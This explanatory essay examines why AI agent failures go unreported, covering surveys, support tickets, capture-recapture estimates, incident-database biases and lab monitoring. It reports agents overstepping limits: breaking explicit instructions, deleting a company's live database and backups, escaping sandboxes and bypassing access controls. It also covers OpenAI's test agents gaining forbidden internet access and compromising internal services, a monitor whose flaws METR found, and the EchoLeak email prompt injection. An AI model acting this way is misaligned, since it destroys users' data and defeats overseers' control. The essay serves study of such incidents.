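Anthropic has tested a way for outsiders to study usage data without reading conversations. In a 2026 pilot, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai or Claude Code. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered each question for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, possible misuse and accuracy, but the researchers were free to publish findings inconvenient for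 the company.

The same protection makes mistakes hard to find, because nobody can read the conversations to check whether a badly worded question has put them in the wrong category. The outside groups therefore tested their questions on a public collection of chats first, but it contained more casual and creative conversations than Claude normally handles, and some questions that had worked there gave misleading results on the real data. *SWE-chat* would be better for testing questions about overreach, because it consists of coding sessions that researchers can read.

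Neither of the proposed studies would require outsiders to see a conversation. Anthropic could link harmful sessions to later restrictions internally and release only the percentages for each group. The weak point is that outsiders would have to trust the model's grading of which actions were harmful and which ones the user had asked for, unless some users agreed to let them read a sample of conversations.

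## What could surveys and support tickets add?

Usage data might show that a programmer undid an agent's edits and blocked it from a folder two minutes later, but not why. The agent may have accessed something it shouldn't have, or the programmer may have remembered a client's confidentiality rule while cleaning up an ordinary bug. The data also wouldn't show whether the programmer complained to a colleague. To learn these things, someone has to ask the programmer or read any support tickets they have filed.

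### A questionnaire about one event

A short survey could first ask whether, in the past three months, the respondent reduced what an AI agent could do or stopped using one. It would give examples, such as adding a rule, going back to approving each action, disconnecting an account or giving the agent less important work. Anyone who says yes would answer five questions:

1. When did you last do this, and with which agent?
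2. What happened just before? If the agent had done something, what had you asked it to do?
3. What did you change?
4. Before this survey, whom had you told about it, if anyone?
5. What were your reasons, if any, for not telling others?

Nobody has tested this questionnaire, but related studies support some of the choices in it.

The questions concern a single recent event because people remember agents' failures poorly. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Each participant then read scenarios illustrating five of 23 kinds of failure, and for every kind, at least one person said it had happened to them. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery said they had experienced it,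 though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that unaided memory is a poor guide to how common a failure is. Part of that gap comes from their design, since 36 people giving one example each could hardly cover 23 categories well. Reading a scenario may also lead someone to mistake a vaguely similar experience for the same thing. Still, half of a group of frequent users could not produce even one suitable example.

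Examples help people remember, but they can also suggest an answer, so the questionnaire gives examples of what the user might have done and none of what the agent might have done. Users can check a deny rule in a settings file, which should help them give dates.

A survey that asks what people *would* do after an unwanted action would probably overstate how often they de-scope agents. In the same study, participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often changed their instructions or checked the work by hand.

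The questionnaire also leaves out a severity scale. One participant threw away all of an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, yet rated the failure only "slightly serious". A follow-up question about hours lost would be more informative than a severity rating.

Question 2 asks what happened rather than what the agent did wrong, so that respondents can mention a bill, a new company policy or a news story. Asking what the user had requested helps distinguish overreach from a capability failure.

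The survey also needs a free-text answer. Salerno and colleagues dropped their survey question about unexpected agent behaviour because fixed answers felt too restrictive. The stories from their open-ended interviews would be hard to fit into a checklist.

Adding an "Other" box to a list of fixed answers probably wouldn't be enough. Across seven questions in the survey, respondents wrote only 21 such answers, less than 3% of the number they could have written. This may be partly because the listed options suited most people, but relying on the box for the most important answer would be risky. Questions 3 and 4 can use checklists, because the possible changes and the people someone might tell are easier to list in advance.

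Fear of blame affects the last two questions most. "Why didn't you report it?" implies that the respondent should have, so question 5 asks for reasons "if any". In question 4, "nobody" should be the first option so that it looks like an ordinary answer. People who think they gave the agent too much access may not want their manager to read about it, so an outside group should run the survey and give employers only totals.

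### Ask immediately or ask later?

An agent product could ask users for a reason as soon as they tighten the agent's permissions. They would still remember what happened, and answering one optional question would take a few seconds. Mittal and colleagues similarly recommend a lightweight way for users to flag unexpected behaviour as it happens.

The main drawback is that agent products already interrupt people a lot. A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and people could become careless about another pop-up too. The maker could limit the nuisance by asking only a random tenth of the users who restrict an agent. In the invented example used for Bayes' rule, 374 of every 10,000 users restricted an agent in a month. At that rate, a product with a million users would show the question to about 3,700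 people a month, or 0.4% of its users. If a fifth of those people answered, the maker would collect about 750 reasons.

A later survey can cover more, but it takes more of people's time. Mittal and colleagues invited 120 people, and 73 (61%) finished. Those people had already volunteered through a screening survey, and each received $25 for a study that took a median of 42 minutes. An unpaid survey emailed to ordinary customers would surely have a lower completion rate.

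Either method can be biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 users who restricted the agent see the pop-up, and 200 of them did so because of overreach. If 40% of those 200 answer, but only 15% of the other 800 do, the maker gets 80 answers about overreach and 120 about other things. Overreach would seem to explain 40% of restrictions when it explains 20%. If people who blame themselves tend to dismiss the question, the answers could instead understate overreach.

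The maker can partly check for this because it may know which users restricted the agent after an interruption, even when they give no reason. If those users are overrepresented among respondents, the maker can give their answers less weight.

The pop-up also never appears for users who leave every setting alone but give the agent safer work, or who stop opening the product. It can't show whether users stay silent about the restriction, because they have had no time to tell anyone, and answering the question is itself a report to the maker. The pop-up is therefore better for finding out why people restrict an agent, and the later survey is better for finding out whom they told.

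No published study found so far compares the two methods for AI agents. A maker could compare them by randomly assigning users who tighten an agent's permissions to get either the pop-up or a survey two weeks later. If overreach were much more common among one group's reasons, the difference would come from how people answered, since the groups were otherwise alike.

### Herb Sutter's poll

Herb Sutter, who writes and speaks about the C++ programming language, took a simpler approach in *Poll* (2026). In April, Sutter invited blog readers to vote anonymously on whether they had seen AI agents do harm. The post first listed kinds of harm that Sutter had been hearing about from people at various companies, such as agents escaping a sandbox, deleting live data or acting after someone had explicitly told them not to. It also linked to a widely shared story about an agent that destroyed a company's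 production data.

Readers could count any harm they had "personally observed or heard about directly from someone who did personally observe it". The result is hard to interpret because one event can produce many votes. If an engineer sees an agent delete a database and tells five colleagues, all six can truthfully report harm. The post also influenced who was likely to vote and what they had in mind. Someone with a dramatic story has more reason to take part than someone whose agent has never caused trouble, even though Sutter invited votes for "no" harm.

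A self-selected poll like this can show that a problem exists outside the few cases in the news, but any percentage from it describes only the people who voted. Because it is anonymous, it may reach people who would never put their name to a complaint. A similar poll could at least collect examples of events that voters did not report, if it had separate answers for "saw it" and "heard about it" and asked whether the voter had reported the event anywhere.

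Judging by Sutter's reason for running the poll, people at several companies had been talking privately about agents' failures. Those conversations leave no record for anyone to study.

### Requests that never mention a failure

Some users do write to the maker, but only to ask for help. One might write only "How do I stop it editing other folders?" The word "other" suggests that the agent has already edited the wrong folder, but the user hasn't said so. Support staff would probably send instructions for adding a deny rule and close the ticket, so the maker would have helped the user de-scope its agent without learning why.

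People who code such tickets, meaning that they sort them into categories, should record what the user wants separately from what the agent did. These examples are invented:

| Ticket | What the user wants | Unwanted action |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I stop it editing other folders?" | Tighter limits | Implied |
| "It emptied my test database. Can I undo that?" | Recovery | Described |
| "Our policy says it must ask before every command. Where do I set that?" | Tighter limits | None |
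| "Why does it keep asking about every file?" | Looser limits | None |

If the coders used a single category called "agent failure", they would have to guess how to code the first ticket. The easiest way to avoid guessing is for support staff to ask one question in their reply, "Did something happen that made you want this?"

#### Public issue trackers

Outsiders usually can't read support tickets, so researchers study public issue trackers, where users report bugs and request features. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 16,586 issues from the trackers of 13 AI coding models and tools. Three AI models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures. The most common type, with 221 cases, was an agent breaking an explicit instruction or constraint. Destructive operations accounted for 134 cases and bypassed access controls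 for 100, though one issue could count under several types.

The manual review excluded "feature requests framed as safety concerns". This makes sense in a study of confirmed failures, but the discarded issues could easily include a request for a way to keep the agent out of other folders.

In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied 3,864 closed bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They removed reports that they attributed to misuse or configuration errors, which could include reports from users who thought they had given an agent too much access. They also wrote that users rarely report that a model misunderstood instructions, and that an occasional misunderstanding isn't really a bug.

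The 221 issues with broken instructions that Al Hasan and Biswas found are only about 1.3% of the 16,586 they started with, so their result is consistent with the other study's finding that such reports are rare. Broken instructions can still be common in practice even if few appear in a tracker. Developers objected often in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, so most objections may never be reported outside the conversation.

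Public reports also tend to describe serious events. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of their 547 cases high or critical. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 205 of them from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track bugs. In 50 of the 290, the agent understood the task but went beyond its scope. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Among the reports that showed whether the harm was recoverable, 40% involved permanent loss.

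People who can restore a file in a few seconds probably don't bother to report the damage, so it seems unlikely that 40% of all the harm agents do to files is permanent. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026), another study of public issues, warns that issue reports don't capture the true rate of bugs, and that failures may stay hidden if they happen in private systems or are hard to diagnose. *Wink* (2026) studied developers' real interactions with agents inside one company and found types of failure that don't appear in public datasets.

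#### Checking the coding

Two people should code the same tickets without seeing each other's answers. Simple agreement can look impressive when most tickets are irrelevant, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of tickets on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that both coders say 20 of 200 tickets imply an unwanted action, both say 160 don't, and each says yes to ten that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of tickets. But each coder says yes to 15% of tickets, so they would agree on 74.5% by chance, and κ is only 0.61.

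In *The CASE Framework* (2026), two AI models from different companies classified 363 possible incidents and disagreed on 32. They agreed on 91%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.643. Most of the disagreements were what the paper calls "scope-boundary judgment calls".

Training can help coders agree. In Al Hasan and Biswas's study, the annotators worked through 100 issues together, and their agreement with the lead author was then 0.93 and 1.00 on sets of 30 and 39. Those sets are small, and high agreement doesn't prove that the coders are right, since people who learn the same mistaken rule will also agree. Tickets that only imply a problem will probably be harder to code than confirmed failures.

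An AI classifier could handle more tickets than people can, but it would need a similar check. Mittal and colleagues used one on Reddit posts and deliberately favored precision over completeness. When it identified a failure, it was right about 95% of the time, averaged over the categories, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures that human coders had found. Accepting more false alarms and having people remove them would work better for finding quiet requests for tighter limits.

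#### Linking tickets to settings

A ticket is much more useful when the maker can connect it to the user's sessions and settings. Suppose the engineer in the earlier invented example had asked support how to keep the agent out of other folders. The transcript would show edits in three projects, the ticket would show that the user objected to something, and the settings would later show two new deny rules. Each record is ambiguous alone, but together they would be strong evidence that the user de-scoped the agent because of overreach.

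A deny rule added after a support ticket may only show that the user followed the instructions from support. To find the cause, an investigator has to look at what the agent did before the ticket.

The maker should also check how often a ticket and a restriction would coincide by chance. If 3% of users restrict an agent in a typical month, about 0.7% do so in a typical week. If 25% of people who ask about folder access restrict the agent within a week, coincidence explains very few of those cases. Shared team accounts could still cause false links, and the maker would need a legal basis for combining support records with usage data.

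### Estimating the cases nobody found

Tickets and transcripts can also help estimate how many cases appear in neither. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Researchers mark and release some fish, then later see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a maker looks for overreach in one set of accounts during one month. It finds 60 cases in support tickets and 150 by reviewing transcripts, with six cases on both lists. The tickets therefore include 6/150, or 4%, of the cases that the reviewers found. If the tickets also include 4% of all cases, the total is

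60 × 150 / 6 = 1,500

This simple formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction gives

(60 + 1)(150 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 1,315

The two lists contain 204 different cases, so about 1,100 would be missing from both. The uncertainty is large because the estimate depends on only six matches between the lists. The usual 95% interval around Chapman's estimate runs from roughly 480 to 2,150.

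That interval also depends on the method's assumptions holding. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, cites a 1995 review by Hook and Regal on the two that fail most often, which are that the lists are independent and that every case is equally likely to be caught.

Severity violates both. A user whose database disappears is more likely to write to support, and a reviewer is more likely to notice the deletion in a transcript. The following invented cases produce exactly the same lists:

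| | True cases | In tickets | In transcript review | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Mild | 2,600 | 40 | 130 | 2 |
| Total | 2,700 | 60 | 150 | 6 |

The true total is 2,700 cases, but the simple formula still gives 1,500. Severe cases are only 4% of the total but account for four of the six matches, so the lists seem to cover a larger share of the cases than they do. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) describes the same effect in records of deaths at sea, where positive dependence between lists lowers the estimated number of missing cases.

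Estimating severe and mild cases separately would give the right answer here, 100 severe and 2,600 mild. But the estimate for mild cases would depend on two matches, and if there were only one match, it would double to 5,200.

Mistakes in the lists can be just as damaging:

| Mistake | Effect on the simple estimate |
|---|---|
| Three of the six matches are different events on the same account | It should be 3,000, so 1,500 is too low |
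| The maker missed three real matches | It should be 1,000, so 1,500 is too high |
| 50 of the unmatched transcript cases weren't overreach | It should be 1,000, so 1,500 is too high |

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on a related problem, counting actions that were missing from agents' logs. In simulations where records had exact identifiers, the method's 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. When Theodoro instead matched records by what the action did, coverage fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in another, and nothing in the results revealed the problem.

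Support tickets often describe an event without identifying the session, so a maker would face the same difficulty. A support form inside the product could attach the session ID automatically, if the user agreed.

The two sources should also fail for different reasons. In another of Theodoro's tests, the same outage affected two activity logs, and the interval estimated from those logs alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state raised that to 269 runs. Tickets and transcripts differ more than two activity logs do, but severity still affects both.

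Reviewers can largely break that connection by reading randomly chosen sessions without knowing which ones led to tickets. Severe cases are then no more likely to be sampled than mild ones, though reviewers may still recognise the severe ones more easily. If reviewers read a random 10% of sessions and find 150 cases, they can estimate a total of 1,500 without using the tickets.

The tickets could still help estimate how much overreach gets reported and check the reviewers' accuracy. If six of 150 cases matched tickets, about 4% of overreach would have reached the support desk, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 8%. A random 10% sample should also include about six of the 60 ticket cases. If the reviewers had flagged only three of those six, they would probably be missing many other cases too.

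## How do unreported failures distort incident databases?

To file a support ticket, one person writes to one company. Getting a failure into a public incident database is much harder. Usually somebody has to make the failure public, a journalist has to write about it, and the database then has to add the article.

### How the databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving AI. Its editorial guide treats a report as evidence of an incident, so editors normally add a second article about the same event to the existing entry.

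Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents there, drawn from 5,866 submissions. 123 named people sent 84% of the submissions. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to read, though some run searches or set up alerts. Reporting was even more concentrated in May 2024, when four named people accounted for about half of the incidents, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. The most common sources were American and British outlets such as the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times.

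The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (where it plausibly could have) and unrelated news. The models examine about 1,000 events a day and keep 10 or 30 (the page gives both figures). The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, so a later article will probably become a separate entry.

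Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, but also found many duplicates, as well as articles about general patterns. The OECD acknowledges that its entries are probably only a subset of the incidents and hazards worldwide, and is developing a form for open submissions.

Companies seldom report these events voluntarily. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three public databases into a dataset of 9,001 incidents since 2016. They could compare 1,901 of these with US securities filings from before and after the event. The companies that provided or deployed the AI had reported fewer than 2% of those 1,901 incidents.

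### Six places to lose a case

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a six-stage funnel. The pass rates below are invented because nobody has measured them for agents.

| Stage | What has to happen | Pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | An agent does something harmful | | 10,000 |
| Detection | The harm is visible to somebody | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Attribution | They recognise it as an AI failure | 0.5 | 2,500 |
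| Recording | A record exists and survives | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches somebody who reports it | 0.05 | 50 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.2 | 10 |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 0.8 | 8 |

A case of silent de-scoping has passed the first stage, because the user noticed what the agent did. It may fail at attribution if the user or their employer blames a person or a setting instead of the agent. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the AI Incident Database in *From Incidents to Insights* and found that companies often blamed a third party or the user when commenting to journalists and regulators. When a hospital's sepsis-prediction tool made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust the tool.

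More cases are lost at the recording stage. When a user undoes an agent's edits by hand, the only record may be a temporary session transcript. Even if a record survives, the case goes undisclosed because the user tells nobody.

Some of these cases would fail the last stage even if users published them. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the AI Incident Database had built up a backlog of "issues" that didn't qualify because its definition requires an event, not just a risk. Near harm counts, but an editor could reasonably decide that a few unwanted edits, discarded before anyone saved them, were neither a harm nor a near harm.

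Disclosure also has the most room for improvement in this example. Detecting every harmful action would only double the number of entries, to 16, while disclosing all 1,000 recorded cases would raise it to 160.

### Too few cases, and the wrong mixture

First, unreported failures make harm look less common than it is. The database in the example has only eight entries, 0.08% of the harmful actions, which could easily give the impression that agents rarely do harm.

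In a case study, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases from 2024 in which a chatbot had encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, and found two. From usage figures, they estimated that this had happened in about 2.4 million conversations. The estimate is rough, and most of those conversations probably never led to an injury that a newspaper could report, but the researchers are right to treat a database count only as a minimum.

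The second distortion is in which kinds of events the database contains. Events are more likely to enter it if they are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously caused by AI, and if the victim speaks English and is willing to talk. Slow or subtle harm is less likely to enter it, particularly where somebody has a reason to keep quiet. Richards and colleagues add that the media favour surprising and controversial events, so the database can't be treated as a representative record of what happens.

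The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall just because journalists have become more interested in another.

An agent's harmful action is most likely to enter a database when the loss is permanent and visible to outsiders. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 harmful actions were of this kind, each with a 5% chance of producing an entry, and the rest were mild or private.

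| | Harmful actions | Entries | Entries × 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and public | 100 | 5 | 6,250 |
| Mild or private | 9,900 | 3 | 3,750 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8 | 10,000 |

Severe failures are 1% of the harmful actions but 63% of the entries.

The last column assumes that an analyst somehow learns that the database contains one in 1,250 cases and multiplies every count by 1,250. The total is right, but the estimate for severe failures is more than 60 times too high, and the estimate for mild ones is less than half the true figure. The correct multipliers are 20 for severe failures and 3,300 for mild ones. No multiplier could recover a kind of failure that had no entries.

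Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that whether a case is missing depends on what the analyst wants to know. Whether a failure is reported can depend on how severe it was and who is blamed for it. If users blame themselves whenever an agent's permissions allowed what it did, the database will contain mostly cases in which an agent broke an explicit limit. A reader might conclude that agents rarely do harm within their permissions, when users had classified those cases as human error and not reported them.

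To find the right multiplier for each kind of failure, researchers would have to review randomly chosen sessions, since severity can distort capture-recapture too.

### Fewer entries from an equally dangerous agent

Third, the number of entries can fall even when the agent has not become safer. Suppose the 10,000 harmful actions came from a million risky ones, such as deletions and changes to live systems, so that 1% of risky actions did harm. If users then allow only half as many risky actions after some bad experiences, harmful actions fall to 5,000 and entries to four, although 1% of risky actions still do harm.

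Other changes would produce the same four entries:

| What changed | Risky actions | Harmful actions | Harmful share | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 8 |
| Users allow half as many risky actions | 500,000 | 5,000 | 1% | 4 |
| The agent becomes half as likely to do harm | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 4 |
| People disclose half as many cases | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 4 |
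| Severe failures fall from 100 to 20 | 1,000,000 | 9,920 | 0.99% | 4 |

Only the third row describes an agent that has become much safer overall, and the database alone can't distinguish it from the others.

Restrictions are more likely to slow a rise in entries than to cause a fall, because people are using agents more and, in Claude Code at least, loosening their settings on average. Either way, the count is lower than it would have been if users had kept giving the agent the same opportunity to cause harm.

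Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. This holds if a database misses the same share of cases every year. For agents, that share probably changes, because products can make it easier to restrict an agent and journalists can lose interest after several similar stories about deleted databases.

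The insurance paper *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern. It builds one index of AI incidents and another of AI use, and finds that the ratio of incidents to use fell by more than 80% between 2023 and 2025. In one comparison, entries about generative AI in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while companies' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, so entries per dollar fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level.

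They think the overall decline is consistent with AI becoming more reliable per unit of use, but they also describe two biases in the database. Public attention to AI increases reporting, while familiarity reduces it because individual failures stop being news. They suspect the second effect is much larger, which would make AI look safer than it is.

Under-reporting could explain the whole fall to 8.7% only if the chance that a failure became an entry had dropped by about 91% in two years. That seems too large a drop, but under-reporting could explain a substantial part of the fall. Trout and colleagues also recalculated the overall ratio with one or two data series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual series. Leaving out one or two series can't remove a bias that several of them share, though, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that nobody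 knows how often AI fails inside companies, which have reputations to protect.

### What to divide by

To tell whether an agent is more dangerous or just more widely used, an analyst has to divide harm by exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as the opportunity for harm to occur. In their self-harm study, they estimated that US users sought help about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, even though matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12.

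They could do this because OpenAI had published how many users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly, but they had to assume that other companies' chatbots were similar. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59% probability that the problem was growing in scale but becoming less harmful per conversation, 32% that the data were inconclusive, and 10% that it was getting worse in both respects.

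The number of users is a poor measure of exposure to harm from agents, because it stays the same when people keep an agent but forbid it to delete anything. Spending is little better, because a company that moves its agent from live databases to drafting documents may spend more while exposing itself to less harm.

The choice of denominator could change what a regulator does. Mengesha and colleagues categorize problems by whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. In the example where users allow half as many risky actions, an analyst who divides by the number of users sees steady exposure and falling harm per user. Under the simple version of their scheme, this problem is "Receding" and may need no further intervention. An analyst who divides by risky actions sees falling exposure and unchanged harm per risky action. Under the scheme, this problem is "Concentrating", and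 the recommended response is targeted protection.

A single count of risky actions can still mislead, because people tend to restrict the most dangerous ones. Suppose that half of the million risky actions affect live databases, where 1.8% do harm, and half affect test folders, where 0.2% do. The overall rate is 1%. Users then halve the actions on live databases and leave the rest alone:

(250,000 × 1.8% + 500,000 × 0.2%) / 750,000 ≈ 0.73%

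The overall rate has fallen by more than a quarter, even though the agent is as dangerous as before in each setting. A usable denominator would therefore count the actions an agent carried out, separately for each type of action and for live and test systems. Attempts blocked by a rule or classifier should be counted separately, since they do no harm but still show what the agent tried to do. Only the organizations that build or use agents have the logs needed for these counts, and no public incident database contains them.

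### What an entry would need to contain

Even a complete list of events wouldn't show how many involved misalignment. Ezell and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor don't collect the logs, system details and tool information that investigators need to find the cause of an agent's failure.

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include a redacted activity log, the exact versions of the model and the surrounding system, and a list of the agent's tools and what each allowed it to do. Developers would keep more sensitive material for investigators, including records of changes between versions and the state of each tool before, during and after the event. Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping logs for longer when an agent works in a risky setting, such as one where it can make purchases.

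One example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe what could happen, but not why Copilot complied. It may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or it may have recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first would be a capability failure and the second would be much more worrying, but a database entry based on the advisories would look the same in both cases.

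Broad categories can also hide differences between incidents. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, about two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, but a simple classification could treat them as the same kind of accident. With agents, "data loss" could cover both a deletion caused by a mistyped path and one that the user had explicitly forbidden.

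Ezell and colleagues also note that users may be the only ones who know which permissions and accounts they gave an agent. Database operators could ask users to list these for both before and after the event. The database would then record any de-scoping, at least in reported cases.

### Cyera's 188 cases

Some collections focus on agent failures. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with an AI model, and checked the results by hand. They confirmed 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system did harm without an outside attacker.

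They work for Cyera, which sells data-security software, including a product called Agent Guardian, and so benefits if customers think the problem is large and growing. Many of the cases are nonetheless real and serious. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was supposed to be working in a test environment. After a problem with a credential, it deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds.

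The statistics are weaker evidence than the individual cases. The published categories add up to 218, so they must either overlap or include some attacks. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but they don't divide the counts by usage, and growing public interest in such stories could also have contributed. The collection also draws on the AI Incident Database and the OECD's data, so it isn't an independent check on either.

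Collections built from other sources contain a different mixture:

| Collection | Source | Cases | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halamish and Tokarev | Incident databases, press, research and online forums | 188 without an attacker | Deleted data or code (65 of the 218 categorised) |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Public issue trackers | 547 | Broken instructions or constraints (40%) |
| Tang and colleagues | Recorded coding sessions | 16,118 | Broken instructions (38%) |

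The totals aren't comparable, because most of the 16,118 episodes were far less serious than a deleted database. The categories aren't comparable either, because Cyera sorts mainly by the damage and the other two by what the agent did wrong. But the contrast fits the composition problem. Developers often object when an agent ignores an instruction, while the public mostly hears about it when the agent also destroys something.

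Halamish and Tokarev think their collection misses many cases, especially those where an agent bypassed a restriction or gained extra access. They say these cases often do no visible damage, which makes it easier for a company to "quietly revert the change or overlook it entirely". This comes close to describing silent de-scoping, though they base the claim on conversations with customers and give no figures.

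### What the databases are still good for

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database so that developers could avoid repeating each other's failures, much as airlines learn from crashes. A defender could therefore reply that the database exists to help developers learn from individual cases, and that nobody should expect it to measure how often AI fails.

This reply is valid but limited. A company can learn from the PocketOS incident that an agent working on a test system shouldn't be able to reach backups, even if the company doesn't know how often agents delete them. One well-documented case can also show that a type of failure is possible and give researchers a scenario for testing new models.

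But teaching from cases requires detail, and aviation has investigators to provide it. Richards and colleagues accept that the AI Incident Database falls short of its original purpose, because news articles rarely explain what went wrong technically. Its editors tried to make up for this by recording official responses from companies. Of the 962 incidents Richards and colleagues studied, 48 had reports marked as responses, and 97% of those reports did not meet the database's own definition. The few real responses promised to learn from the event without explaining what the company had learned. Richards and colleagues see more value in the database as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react to AI failures.

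The choice of cases also affects how useful a database is for teaching. Aviation collects reports of near misses as well as accidents, and a near miss can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is an unwanted action that a user caught, reversed and then blocked from happening again with a deny rule. Silent de-scoping keeps these cases out of the database.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks, evaluating safeguards and estimating risks for insurance. Databases can still largely serve the first two uses despite unreported failures, as long as nobody treats the absence of a case as evidence of safety. Estimating insurance risk requires incident rates, so public entries would have to be combined with claims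 and usage data.

The distortion is worst when a database is used to evaluate safeguards, because the incident count can fall when users restrict their agents, just as it would with a better safeguard. If entries about Claude Code had fallen after auto mode became the default, the cause might have been auto mode's classifier, deny rules that users had added, or journalists moving on to other stories.

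## What does this mean for how AI labs monitor deployed agents?

A public database can't show whether fewer incidents mean a better agent. The companies that make agents are better placed to find out because they hold some of the session records. The most detailed accounts of how labs monitor agents cover use by their own staff and in tests, not use by customers, but they show how a company can miss a warning or misread it.

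### Employees' reports miss cases

In March 2026 OpenAI described a system that reviews its employees' sessions with coding agents. The system had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, or six or seven a day, which is few enough for people to read them all. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

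The monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported, as well as cases that OpenAI thinks would probably have gone unnoticed. Employees' reports therefore missed some misbehaviour, though IT Brief UK doesn't give the number of extra cases. Customers' reports probably miss more, because many people at OpenAI know what a misbehaving agent looks like and have an internal channel for reporting it.

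Matching employees' reports is a low bar for the monitor, because employees can only report what they notice. Even if a monitor catches all *n* cases in a sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is about 10% with 30 employee reports and 1% with 300. These limits apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour that employees recognise.

OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much real misbehaviour its monitor misses. In October METR stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

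### OpenAI's restrictions in July 2026

A company can also notice the behaviour, restrict its agents and still not learn enough from it. This happened at OpenAI before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the incident that later led American banks to limit their own agents. The models were working in a test environment without the safeguards that customers' agents have, so the case is weak evidence of how often deployed agents misbehave. It is useful because OpenAI's technical report, published in August, sets out the order in which people made decisions.

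| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents behaving unexpectedly and getting internet access against the rules |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to one of the tests, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service |
| 5–6 July | Staff removed a shared credential and restricted what agents could request |
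| 7 July | The tests resumed |
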